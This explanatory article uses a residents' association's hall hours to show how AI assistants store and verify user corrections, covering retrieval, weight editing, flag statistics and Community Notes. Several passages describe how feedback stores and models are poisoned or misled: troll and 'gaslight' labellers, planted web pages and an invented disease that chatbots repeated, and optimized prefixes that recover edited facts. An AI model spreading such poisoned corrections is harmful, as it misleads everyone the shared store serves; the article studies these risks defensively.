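# How an AI assistant can learn from verified corrections, and what to check before a stored correction changes its answers

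## How a stored correction changes later answers

A stored correction is a factual statement that someone has saved so that an AI assistant can read it when answering later questions. Many organisations run such assistants for their members, customers or staff, usually by connecting a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) to their own documents. The people asking questions are often the first to notice when the assistant is wrong. If the assistant uses their correction in later answers, one complaint can fix the error for everyone, but a mistaken correction can also give everyone a wrong answer.

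A language model produces an answer from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and its context, the text it is given at that moment. When a user types "no, it closes at eleven", the correction is added to the context, but the weights don't change. The model will usually take the correction into account for the rest of the conversation, but it is lost when the conversation ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts every session with a fresh context. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes how the companies that train models update the weights centrally, every few weeks or months, and not after each exchange with a user. A correction that should outlast the conversation therefore has to be stored, and software has to add it to the model's context later.

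### From a flag to a changed answer

Suppose a residents' association has an assistant that answers members' questions. In mid-November, a member asks when the community hall closes on Saturday. The assistant finds the 2023 house rules in the association's documents and answers 22:00. The member replies that the hall actually closes at 23:00.

That message is a flag, a user's report that an answer is wrong. It also contains a correction, a specific factual statement to replace what the assistant said. Many flags, such as "that can't be right", contain no correction but are still useful because they help someone find possible errors. So far, the association has two claims about the hall and no good reason to prefer either. The member may have been at a party there last week, or may be remembering another hall's hours.

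The association's secretary checks the correction against the committee's minutes. She is the reviewer, the person who decides whether a correction may affect later answers. The minutes are a record, meaning a document or database entry that was made independently of the assistant and has authority on the fact in question. The minutes of 14 October show that the committee decided to keep the hall open until 23:00 on Fridays and Saturdays from 1 November. It still closes at 22:00 on other days. The member was right about Saturday, but "the hall closes at 23:00" would be false five days a week, so the secretary rewrites the sentence before saving it.

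She saves it as an entry in the correction store, the collection of corrections that the assistant can read when it answers. The entry looks like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Wording | The community hall closes at 23:00 on Fridays and Saturdays. |
| Scope (the cases it applies to) | Community hall; Fridays and Saturdays; from 1 November 2026 |
| Earlier answer | 22:00, from the house rules of 2023 |
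| Provenance (its history) | A member flagged the answer on 15 November; the secretary checked the minutes of 14 October and approved the entry on 16 November |

The entry has no effect until the secretary publishes it, which means making it available to the assistant for use in answers.

Software agents that learn from their own mistakes can keep very similar entries. In *COUNTERMEM* (2026), a memory design for such agents, the system tries an alternative action from the same starting point as the original one and compares the results. It saves the alternative only if the check runs to completion and

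Δ = U(result of the alternative) − U(result of the original) > ε,

where U is a score between 0 and 1 and ε is the smallest gain worth keeping. The saved item holds the situation, the old action, the better action, the results of the check and the conditions under which the correction applies. A fix for a database query that missed a boundary value, for example, applies only where the request has inclusive wording such as "at least". A query is easy to check in this way because a computer can run both versions. Nobody can run a closing time, which is why the secretary needed the minutes.

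A week later another member asks how late a birthday party can go on in the hall on Saturday. Before the model sees the question, a search step called retrieval selects which stored texts to show it. A common method turns every text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software then compares the question's vector *a* with each stored vector *b* by their cosine similarity,

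cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 when the directions coincide and near 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. If the best match scores above a set threshold, the software copies that entry into the context next to the question. The model reads both and answers 23:00. Its weights are the same as in the week before, and only the text in front of it has changed.

A true and published entry can still go astray at this point. "When does the hall close on Tuesday?" looks almost the same as the question about Saturday, so a search by similarity alone may well fetch the entry for both. *COUNTERMEM* deals with this by using similarity only to find candidates and then checking the stored conditions against the new task. The search may also fetch the old house rules along with the entry, and then the model has both 22:00 and 23:00 in front of it. Anthropic warns users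 of Claude Code that the model treats saved instructions as context and not as enforced settings, and that it may pick arbitrarily between two that conflict. (Whether an assistant fetched the entry at all is something its operator can test separately.)

### Three places to keep a correction

The new closing time can go in the correction store, but the secretary could instead amend the house rules, so that the assistant finds 23:00 where it used to find 22:00. Alternatively, someone with access to the model could alter its weights. The choice matters because these options differ in how easily a person can read the correction, limit it to the right cases and remove it.

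A separate entry does well on all of these. The secretary can read it, narrow its scope by editing a line, and delete it without changing anything else. *Panini* (2026), which proposes a structured external memory for language models, also argues for discrete records that someone can verify, update or remove one at a time. But a separate entry adds work to every question because, as *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) points out, the search takes time and the fetched text lengthens the context.

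A separate entry also leaves the outdated text in place. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) examines this arrangement, in which corrections are served beside an outdated memory as a stopgap until someone rebuilds it. When the model was given only the outdated text, it answered all 328 test items wrongly. Given only the corrected text, it answered 228 correctly and still failed on the other 100, although there was no outdated text to contradict the correction. An operator should therefore check the answer even after confirming that the entry reached the model.

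Amending the house rules removes the contradiction at its source and also helps members who read the rules on the noticeboard. The correction covers whatever the new wording says, and anyone who has kept the old version can restore it. But the secretary may have no right to change the rules without a vote, and the old time may survive in other copies, such as a welcome leaflet. ChatGPT users have the same problem with leftover copies. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the product stores saved memories separately from the chats they came from, so deleting one leaves the other. To remove a remembered detail, a user has to delete the memory, the original chat and any file or connected app that repeats it. The hall would probably do best to publish the entry at once, amend the rules at the next opportunity, and then retire the entry.

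Developers can also store a correction by changing the model's weights. Researchers who edit models usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (community hall, closing time on Saturday, 22:00). The common methods identify the weights that contribute most to producing the object and change them so that the model is more likely to produce 23:00 instead. The assistant then needs no search or extra text to give the new time. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that knowledge held in the weights may generalise beyond the case that prompted the update. This is an advantage for skills, but less clearly one for a closing time, because a correction about the hall should not change the assistant's answers about the tennis court.

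Nobody can read a correction in a model's weights. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, points out that an edit also comes without a log, so an operator who wants to undo it cannot look up what the model held before. The scope of an edit is also hard to control. *Panini* cites a 2022 result in which edited models got worse after as few as ten updates. Newer methods do far better on the usual tests, but those tests miss some of the damage. In the clearest experiment in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026), a model kept exactly the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after 1,000 edits. Yet its error in selective prediction, roughly the skill of telling which answers deserve trust, rose twentyfold compared with a model whose weights had received random changes of matching size. The study tested facts that nobody had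 edited, and the model's ability to weigh the text in its context against what its weights suggest. An assistant that works by reading retrieved documents depends on that ability.

Removing the old fact is harder still. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether an edit deletes the old fact or only hides it. They trained a short prefix, sixteen vectors placed in front of a question, on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others. The prefix brought back the model's original answer for 80% of those, averaged over three models and five editing methods. A prefix made of ordinary text did so for 49%. No resident will type such a prefix by accident, since the researchers had to search for it by optimisation. The largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Even so, the edited model probably still contains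 the old closing time.

Removing one edit while keeping the rest is a separate research problem. Earlier methods mostly remove all the edits together. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to shrink only the parts of the weights that carry the unwanted facts. In one test on GPT2-XL, an older model, 74% of the edits meant to be kept still gave the same answer afterwards, compared with 21% when all the edits were removed together. The method is designed for cases where nobody has kept the original model or a list of the edits. An operator who has kept both can return to the original model and reapply the good edits, which is slow but requires no new research.

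Some edits to a model's weights can be undone. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) puts each edit into a small add-on module with its own key; deleting the key restores the model's earlier answer and leaves the other edits in place. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) writes new facts into the rounding gaps of a compressed model and keeps the update as a separate file, which the operator can subtract. However, subtraction removes everything in that file, and later updates weaken earlier ones: after five more rounds, the model retained 19% of what it had first learned, or 85% when the researchers replayed older material along the way. Both designs keep edits apart from the shared weights. This gives them the main advantage of a separate entry, which is that it can be removed, but a secretary can't check a file of numbers against the minutes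 as they could a readable entry. An association that rents its model from a large provider will also normally have no access to the weights.

### The first demonstrations

Programs in the 1970s and 1980s already stored their failures and the fixes for them. Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Repair*, applied the idea to language models with a system called FBNet. It corrects scripts, which are ordered lists of steps towards a goal, written by an existing model that the researchers left unchanged. For the goal of seeing an alligator, that model wrote a script in which driving to the zoo and getting into the car could come in either order. A user would comment, in general terms, that people get into a car before driving. A second model, the corrector, turned the comment into a specific edit of the script, and FBNet stored the comment with the faulty script as its key. When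 a new script was similar enough to a stored one (the threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.9), FBNet retrieved the old comment and the corrector applied it to the new script.

The team trained the corrector on 843 examples from crowdworkers. When given a comment written for the script it was correcting, it produced exactly the right edit 38% of the time, against 3.5% for a version that saw no comments. The paper's abstract reports this as a gain of up to 30 points. Reusing an old comment on a new script worked much less well. To test this, the researchers altered 72 scripts, for example by changing a bus to a train, or lifting blinds to opening an oven door. FBNet made exactly the right edit in 16.7% of cases with comments fetched from memory, against 6.9% without comments. That is about twelve scripts against five, a gap of nearly ten points, although the abstract gives the gain as up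 to 7. Even when the right comment was supplied directly, the score was only 22.2%, so most of the failures came from applying the comment rather than finding it.

The researchers also gave the corrector comments that belonged to other scripts, and its success rate fell to 3%. The version without comments had scored 3.5%, so the wrong comments removed the benefit of feedback but did little further harm. That supports a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that no feedback is better than misleading feedback. The system rarely succeeded at this task without comments, so misleading ones could not lower its score much. The association's assistant is right most of the time, so a false entry could do much more harm.

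Soon afterwards, much of the same team tried the idea on GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, without access to its weights (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022, *MemPrompt*). They asked the model to state how it understood each question along with its answer. When asked for a word similar to "good", GPT-3 answered "wood" and explained that this was a homophone. The user replied that "similar to" means "with a similar meaning", and the system stored that reply under the misunderstood question. When someone later asked for a word similar to "surprised", the system retrieved that reply and added it to the prompt, and GPT-3 answered "amazed".

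The table gives the results as percentages. For the two word tasks, the figures show the share of questions the model understood correctly, which correlated almost perfectly with answering correctly. The middle column shows a cruder method that pasted as much recent feedback into the prompt as would fit. The prompts for the ethics tasks were too long for this method.

| Task | GPT-3 alone | Recent feedback pasted in | MemPrompt |
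|---|---|---|---|
| Word relations (synonyms, homophones and so on) | 37 | 80 | 98 |
| Unscrambling words | 77 | 91 | 90 |
| Ethical judgement, feedback as a category | 48.3 | – | 60.0 |
| Ethical judgement, feedback in free text | 34.4 | – | 45.2 |

Selecting the right piece of feedback made a large difference for word relations and none for unscrambling, though the cruder method cost about three times as much to run. Search quality mattered a great deal in the free-text ethics task, because situations that call for the same comment often share no words. A standard similarity search scored only 38.5. Training another model to guess the comment first and then searching with that guess raised the score to 45.2.

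These are large gains for such a simple mechanism, but the test conditions were favorable. The users were simulated, and their feedback came from the datasets' own labels, so everything in the memory was true. Madaan and colleagues assume no adversarial feedback, which they say is unlikely to hold in practice. Tandon and colleagues also warn that adversarial or incorrect feedback could pollute the memory. Neither system includes a step for checking feedback before storing it.

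For MemPrompt's main tasks, that omission makes some sense. A user who says "I meant a synonym" is the final authority on what they meant, but the member who says the hall closes at 23:00 is not the final authority on its hours. The paper's closest match to the hall example is an appendix on factual questions, such as which languages people speak in Canada, where MemPrompt assumes an expert user who already knows the true answer. Accuracy rose as the memory filled, but the system was mostly retrieving answers to related questions, such as using one celebrity's college to help answer a question about another's. The result is therefore little evidence of how well a single stored fact works when the same question is asked again.

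### Notes without a reviewer

Current agents often write such notes themselves. In Claude Code's auto memory feature, which is on by default in local sessions, the model selects what to save as plain text that the user can read, edit or delete. User corrections are one of the four kinds of note it keeps. *MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, also looks for corrections that users make in passing. It sorts them by whether they apply only to the current task, under certain conditions or for the long term, and then adds, updates or deletes a memory or makes no change. It bases these choices on the conversation and its stored memories, and its feedback procedure has no step in which a person consults an outside record.

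Much of what these systems save concerns the user's own preferences and ways of working, and the user's word is enough to confirm those. The systems can also save factual claims that nobody asked them to keep. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) found that editing the saved notes works better in such cases than retracting the claim in conversation. A false note in a store that serves one person mainly misleads the person who supplied it, but one in the association's store could mislead any of the four hundred people it serves.

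Any rule for admitting entries to a shared store can leave a true correction out or let a false one in. If the association publishes nothing, it never spreads a member's mistake, but the assistant keeps giving 22:00 as the Saturday closing time and people end their parties an hour early. If it publishes every correction on arrival, the Saturday time is fixed within minutes, but when somebody writes that the hall is open until midnight, the assistant repeats that too, and a family may book a band for an evening that has to end at 23:00. Requiring a second flag before publishing would stop some false entries and delay some true ones, as would raising the minimum gain ε in *COUNTERMEM*. Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. Here that evidence came from the meeting minutes, but it took the secretary's time, and the assistant kept giving wrong answers while the flag waited for her.

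## What a flagged correction is, and what several flags show

A correction has to state a specific fact, so the assistant doesn't need to search its records when a message contains no fact to check. "This thing is useless" is a complaint. The user may mean that an answer was wrong, which would make the message a flag, but the assistant still has no statement to check. "Just tell me the time and skip the small talk" is a preference. The user is the final authority on it, and it should not change what anyone else sees.

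Other messages are harder to sort because they look so much like corrections. Each of these mentions the same closing time:

| Message | What it is | What the secretary should do |
|---|---|---|
| "It closes at 23:00." | A correction | Check it against the minutes, including the days it covers |
| "It should close at 23:00." | An opinion about the rules | Pass it to the committee and leave the answer alone |
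| "It closed at 23:00 for our party." | A report of one evening, perhaps an exception | Find out whether a rule or a special permission lay behind it |
| "It closes at 23:00 from May." | News of a change | Check it and, if it is true, save it with a start date |

The report about the party may be true and still not help next Saturday's guests, since the committee may have made an exception or the caretaker may have locked up late. But a member could also run into a new rule without knowing it. The secretary should treat the message as a flag on the old answer and look up the rule herself.

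When a fact has changed, the old answer may have been right when the assistant gave it. In the hall example, 22:00 was right for a Saturday in September but wrong by 15 November. The entry has a start date because a member disputing a charge for overrunning in September would get the wrong rule if the secretary only replaced one time with the other.

Much of the feedback in real conversations is personal. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had one language model find users' objections to answers in recorded chats. Another model then decided whether each objection should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it kept 47.9% of them. A person who reviewed 165 of its decisions agreed with 86%. The filter was meant to drop personal preferences, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should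 be vegan. At least one deployed support system also filters its feedback for usable facts.

### Corrections that last and corrections for one task

*MindMemOS*, the Huawei system, automatically sorts corrections by how long they apply. It saves no new memory from a correction meant for one task, though it may use the correction to remove an older memory that wrongly kept a one-off request. If a correction holds only in certain situations, the system saves those conditions with it. By these rules, it should save no lasting entry from "it closed at 23:00 for our party", but should keep the days in "it closes at 23:00 on Fridays and Saturdays".

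There is little evidence that this sorting works. The Huawei team describes one case. A user had said that tea with one friend would be a relief and that a big dinner felt impossible. The answering model first predicted that she would accept an invitation to play board games with a small group. After the feedback step added more specific notes, the model correctly chose an afternoon of browsing and coffee with one friend. The team acknowledges that one case doesn't establish a general improvement.

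How long to keep a statement is also a separate question from whether it is true. The same team tested a clean-up step that merges and archives old memories, using a benchmark that treats the latest statement as correct even when it is false. One item concerned Nobuhiro Watsuki, the creator of the manga *Rurouni Kenshin*. A later statement said he was famous for *The Fairly OddParents*, an American cartoon. The system archived the true statement, answered with the cartoon, and was marked correct. This is a reasonable way to test whether a system can update its memory, but in the association's store the same rule would let whichever member wrote last decide the answer.

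### What a model misses without a flag

A capable model can find many of its own mistakes if someone asks it to look again. To measure what a user's message adds, Don-Yehiya and colleagues deliberately damaged good answers. They had Gemini 3 Flash swap a cause with its effect, delete a crucial detail, replace one name with another, or reverse a logical condition. In one example, an instruction to delete inactive accounts became an instruction to delete all accounts. Gemini 3 Flash and a second model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the damaged answers with different amounts of help. The table shows the percentage that each model repaired.

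| What the model was told | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B (a much smaller model) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What the problem was | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Even a bare "that's wrong" helped, so flags that offer no replacement are worth keeping. The full correction helped most. The larger model still missed about one error in seven when it worked alone.

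The models also had trouble recognising a repair. The researchers took the cases where Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the damage only with feedback, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answer was better. It chose the repaired one only 54.6% of the time. On real conversations the figure was 34%, with ties counted as misses. In a related test, Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of answers from the smaller model. It picked the repaired answer in 87.7% of cases when it could fix the error without feedback, and in 72.2% when it had needed feedback. An operator who asks the assistant whether a flag is justified is therefore asking about the errors it is worst at recognising.

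The experiment provides less evidence about how often users are right. The simulated users knew exactly what the researchers had damaged, so their feedback was true by design. In the real conversations, an answer counted as repaired if it did what the user had asked for, so a model that followed a false correction would have counted as a success. The automatic scoring was also less reliable in those conversations. Its agreement with a human annotator was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the damaged answers.

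### What three flags add up to

A user who responds to the answer "22:00" with "No, it closes at 23:00" is making two claims, that 22:00 is wrong and that 23:00 is right. Several flags can make it very likely that the old answer is wrong while giving little support to the proposed replacement.

The effect of flags on the old answer is easy to calculate with odds. Suppose that, before anyone complains, the odds that an answer of this kind is wrong are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Suppose also that 3% of readers flag a wrong answer and 1% flag a right one. The likelihood ratio of a flag is then 3, meaning that a flag is three times as likely when the answer is wrong. For *n* independent flags,

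odds afterwards = odds before × 3ⁿ.

One flag raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. Three independent flags raise them to 27 to 4, or 87%. But if all three members are repeating one rumour from the residents' group chat, their flags count as one, and the figure stays at 43%. If two of them share a source and the third was at the hall in person, the flags count as two, and the odds are 9 to 4, or 69%.

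Flags are independent if, once we know whether the answer is right, one member's flag gives no further clue about whether another member will send one. Flags from three people who each stayed in the hall until 22:30 on different Saturdays come close to this. Flags from people who read the same message are not independent, because those people would have passed it on whether it was true or false. The secretary can often tell the two cases apart by asking "how do you know?", and she should keep the reply in the entry's provenance.

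A member who reads the answer and doesn't object provides weak evidence that it is right. With the rates above, each silent reader multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by 0.97/0.99, a reduction of about 2%. After three independent flags, a hundred silent readers would lower the probability that the answer is wrong from 87% to about 47%, so an operator who counts flags should also count readers.

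None of these figures is the probability that the hall closes at 23:00. The three members might propose 22:30, 23:00 and midnight, and at most one of those can be right for a given evening. If they all propose 23:00, that is some evidence for it, but how much depends on how easily they could all have made the same mistake. They could easily have done so here, because three honest members who had each been to a Saturday party would independently give the secretary a closing time that is wrong five days a week.

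### Mistaken, interested and malicious contributors

The likelihood ratio of 3 is invented, but data from an early public chatbot provide some real ratios. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that users could give each message a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs down, they chose a reason, such as "off topic" or "nonsensical / incorrect". The bot then apologised but did not learn from the feedback immediately, because Meta planned to retrain it on large batches of collected data.

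Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) and Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) studied how useful such data were. In the later study, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, three paid crowdworkers judged each sampled message from the bot, and the majority decided. They judged 16.9% of all messages bad, but 46.8% of those that users had flagged as nonsensical or incorrect, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4. The ratio was nearly 8 for "off topic" and about 2 for "other". These ratios measure agreement about the quality of a chat, which is only loosely related to factual truth. An informative flag can still be wrong more often than right, since the crowdworkers saw nothing bad in 53.2% of the messages flagged as nonsensical or incorrect.

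Crowdworkers agreed with a more encouraging 79% of users' dislikes in Meta's first report, but Shuster and colleagues counted a message as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it. Xu and colleagues later used a majority rule on a different sample, where crowdworkers agreed with about 51% of all dislikes.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from honest mistakes. A member of the association may remember another hall's hours or read a notice for the wrong year. Other contributors have an interest in the answer. Someone planning a party would like it to be 23:00, and a neighbour with a bedroom next to the hall would prefer 22:00. Either may be right, and they may know the hours better than anyone else, but their interest makes them more likely to write in. A few keen people can end up supplying most of the corrections, as happened with the edits suggested to Grokipedia, xAI's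 AI-written encyclopedia.

Xu and colleagues classed about 30% of BlenderBot 3's participants as adversarial or toxic. Much of their feedback was still useful, so a moderator who ignored all of them would lose many valid flags. In adversarial conversations, the odds that a message was bad were about 3.6 times as high if it had been flagged as nonsense or an error, compared with 4.9 times in other conversations.

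In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju and colleagues tested ways to limit the damage from deliberate lies. They trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users who each contributed about ten examples. Its error rate was 4% when every user was honest and 31% when half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

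The best filter in that setting trained several models on different parts of the data and had each one predict the labels it hadn't seen. It discarded everything from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, then discarded any remaining labels that disagreed. This brought the error down to 12%. Checking each label without considering who supplied it left the error at 19%. Only banning whole users left it at 23%, partly because these trolls sometimes told the truth. With perfect knowledge of which labels were false, the error would have been 8%.

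No filter worked against what the researchers called gaslight trolls, who submitted only cleverly worded unsafe messages and marked them all as safe. Ordinary training had an error of 21%, and the previously best filter raised it to 28%. The researchers suspect that part of the problem was a lack of correctly labelled examples of the same kind. The association could easily have the same problem. If only one person writes about the hall's hours, a lie can't be checked against another member's message, and most members will send too few flags to build a track record.

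Checked judgements were also worth more than a larger number of unchecked ones. Xu and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people would find a message good or bad. With 94,428 reactions from ordinary users it was right 80.7% of the time, and removing unreliable users raised that to 82.0%. With only 22,928 judgements from crowdworkers it reached 88.8%. (The test labels came from crowdworkers too, which favoured their data.)

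### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, which X uses to add context to misleading posts, is the largest working attempt to get reliable corrections from a crowd with strong, opposing interests. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's. X shows a note publicly only if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes the same rule for its own apps. The software infers which contributors usually disagree from how they have rated other notes, so neither company asks for their politics.

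Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the core formula. Ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), and the software predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

Here μ is a general average and i_u is the user's generosity. The numbers f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. When a note appeals to one camp, the product f_u f_n is positive for raters in that camp and negative for raters in the other, so it accounts for support based on shared viewpoint. The remaining term, i_n, is the helpfulness that raters see in the note regardless of camp. The software publishes a note only if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and some further conditions are met. A note that one camp supports and the other rejects will usually fail, however many supporters it has.

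The formula also holds back notes with few ratings, as if each note started with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. A note with ten real ratings has to score an average of 0.76 above what the software predicts for those raters, while a note with a hundred needs only 0.44. This makes it harder for a few friends to get a note published, but it also keeps many good notes unpublished. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met every other condition and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them.

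Most notes therefore never appear. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found that raters agreed on 11.5% of 1.8 million notes. Posts that got a helpful note waited a median of 15.3 hours for it, and the average was 65.7 hours because some notes came very late. Laprevotte gives more recent figures, with 9% of notes published after an average wait of 26 hours. Some of the wait passes before anyone writes a note. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), the notes that reached helpful status took a median of 5.9 hours if people wrote them and 7.4 hours if a language model did.

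X has tried to speed up Community Notes by letting AI systems write notes, while human raters still decide which ones are shown. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that X's model Grok has also drafted notes since February, which contributors improve through ratings and suggestions. But ratings remain scarce. Of the notes still without a verdict, 54% had fewer than the ten ratings that Miller and colleagues describe as the effective minimum for publication.

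Laprevotte proposes a different remedy: publish a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. In a replay of past data, this rule published the notes that X also published a median of 0.9 hours earlier, and it added about 36,000 more. The rule uses only the strength and spread of the ratings, so it adds no check of whether a note is true.

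The notes that do appear are mostly accurate in the area researchers have checked most closely. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate. But *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) put health notes through an automated check, which rejected 14.0% of those rated helpful as incorrect and 11.7% as irrelevant. After two experts reviewed 89 notes that the check had found relevant but incorrect, the study concluded that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour. The percentages depend on how good the automated check is, but any system that asks people whether a correction is "helpful" could plausibly have the same problem.

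A missing note, however, is almost no evidence of whether a post is accurate. *Fact-check?* (2026) looked at 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok to check. Readers saw a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and on 1.6% of those it judged accurate. If Grok's verdicts are right, false posts get notes more often than accurate ones, but most false posts have none.

Agreement among raters can also break down after a note is published. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later lost their helpful status, largely because of polarised ratings that arrived once the notes were public. A note can therefore disappear without anyone finding an error in it. Organised groups could exploit this. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5 to 20% of raters, acting together, kept helpful notes from appearing, and other work showing that accounts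 can fake agreement between camps. Very active contributors have a large influence even without coordinating. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that a tenth of note writers wrote 58% of the notes they counted, and *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) warns that relying on a few raters may delay agreement.

For the association, this kind of agreement would be more useful than a count of flags. If the party organisers and the neighbour who wants quiet both say that the hall closes at 23:00 on Saturdays, they are unlikely to be repeating the same rumour or acting from the same motive. The method could also do some of a reviewer's work where no record settles the matter, such as deciding whether an answer about a parking dispute leaves out something important.

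People from opposite camps can share the same outdated belief, so their agreement can't replace a record. In October, all of them might have agreed that the hall would still close at 22:00 on the first Saturday in November. Even on X, the crowd relies partly on other people's checks. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found links to professional fact-checkers in 7% of English notes rated helpful and 1% of those rated unhelpful.

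The numbers don't suit a small group either. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that nothing can be published under the rule until raters from both sides turn up, and that a small language community may never have them. The association has four hundred people, few of whom have an opinion about the hall, and it has no long history of ratings that software could use to work out who usually disagrees with whom. Reading the minutes of 14 October is less work than finding ten raters, and the minutes also give the days and the starting date.

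## Checking a correction against records

Verifying a correction means comparing it with a record that is authoritative on the fact, current, applicable to the case and independent of the assistant. The secretary could use the minutes to settle the hall's closing time because they met all four conditions. A document that fails any one of them can mislead the secretary.

Such a comparison is useful if its result would probably have been different had the correction been false. The likelihood ratio used for flags works here too. For a record that agrees with the correction, it is

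L = P(record agrees | correction true) / P(record agrees | correction false).

Suppose the minutes would match 95% of true corrections and 1% of false ones (the figures are invented). L is then 95, and if the minutes match a correction that had a 50% chance of being true, that chance rises to 99%. If a document would match true and false corrections equally often, L is 1, and reading it doesn't help the secretary judge the correction.

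### What each condition prevents

A poster in the hall advertises a dance next Saturday "until 23:00". It is recent, concerns the right hall and evening, and is independent of the assistant. But it lacks authority, because the organiser of the dance wrote it and doesn't set the hall's closing time. Official databases can lack authority too. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes the support system for the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Of the support tickets marked complete, 18% had not been resolved. A ticket's status is therefore good evidence that somebody marked it complete, but weaker evidence that the user's problem was solved.

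The 2023 house rules had authority, covered the right hall and predated the assistant, but the committee has since changed the hours. If the secretary had checked the member's correction against those rules, she would have rejected it because of the same outdated page that misled the assistant.

A current and authoritative record can still be about something other than what the correction covers. For example, the minutes of 14 October support 23:00 for a Saturday but not for a Tuesday. Short extracts make this kind of mismatch easy to miss. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) found in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* that a web search for when Toyota "first" came returned snippets with 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles were about different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the first cars. A reviewer should therefore read the whole item in the minutes, not only the highlighted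 line.

Independence is the hardest condition to judge from the document itself. For example, a neighbourhood website might list the hall's closing time as 22:00 because its editor asked the association's assistant. The secretary might then take the page as confirmation of the assistant's answer and reject a true correction. But the page would show 22:00 whatever the committee had decided, so it is not evidence of the closing time.

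Microsoft's Bing made a similar mistake in 2023, when it presented chatbots' invented descriptions of a paper by the mathematician Claude Shannon as fact. Daniel Griffin, a researcher, had put the descriptions on his blog. According to TechSpot's *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI*, Microsoft corrected the error and suggested that such errors are more likely on subjects about which people have written little online. The opening hours of a community hall are one such subject. A single page can be enough to cause the error. In *The AI Slop Loop*, lilyraynyc describes posting an AI-generated article in January 2026 about a Google update that never happened. Within 24 hours, Google's AI summaries were presenting the update as real, although no other site had mentioned it.

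Finding several pages that agree helps only if they have different origins. In early 2024, a Swedish team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two research papers. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April three major chatbots were describing it as real. Some scientists cited the papers, although at least one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up. SEE Check notes that more citations could have created "multiple seemingly independent sources" for a disease that never existed.

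Search assistants often cite AI-written pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) collected the pages that four AI search engines cited when answering 712 questions, and a detection program classed about 16% of them as AI-generated. Nobody knows how many web pages repeat an AI system's error. An AI-written page may be accurate, but a reviewer usually can't tell where its facts came from.

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) wrote rules against this problem for *AVeriTeC*, a dataset of 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Other people looked for the evidence again, but could not use the fact-checkers' own article or anything published after the claim. About 6% of the answers in one part of the data still came from fact-checking sites. The association could adopt a simpler rule and accept only its own minutes, contracts and official notices as records for the hall.

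### Four possible results

A check can have four results, which are nearly the same as the labels in *AVeriTeC*.

| Result | Example | What the secretary should do |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | A member writes "23:00 on Saturdays", and the minutes agree | Publish the entry with the days and start date from the minutes |
| Contradicted | A member writes "midnight on Saturdays", and the minutes have 23:00 | Reject the correction and tell the member which record she used |
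| Records silent | A member writes that the hall is closed on Christmas Eve, and no record mentions it | Ask someone with authority over the hours, and don't publish the claim as fact |
| Records in conflict | The minutes have 23:00, and the hall's licence has 22:00 | Find out which one governs, and tell members about the conflict until then |
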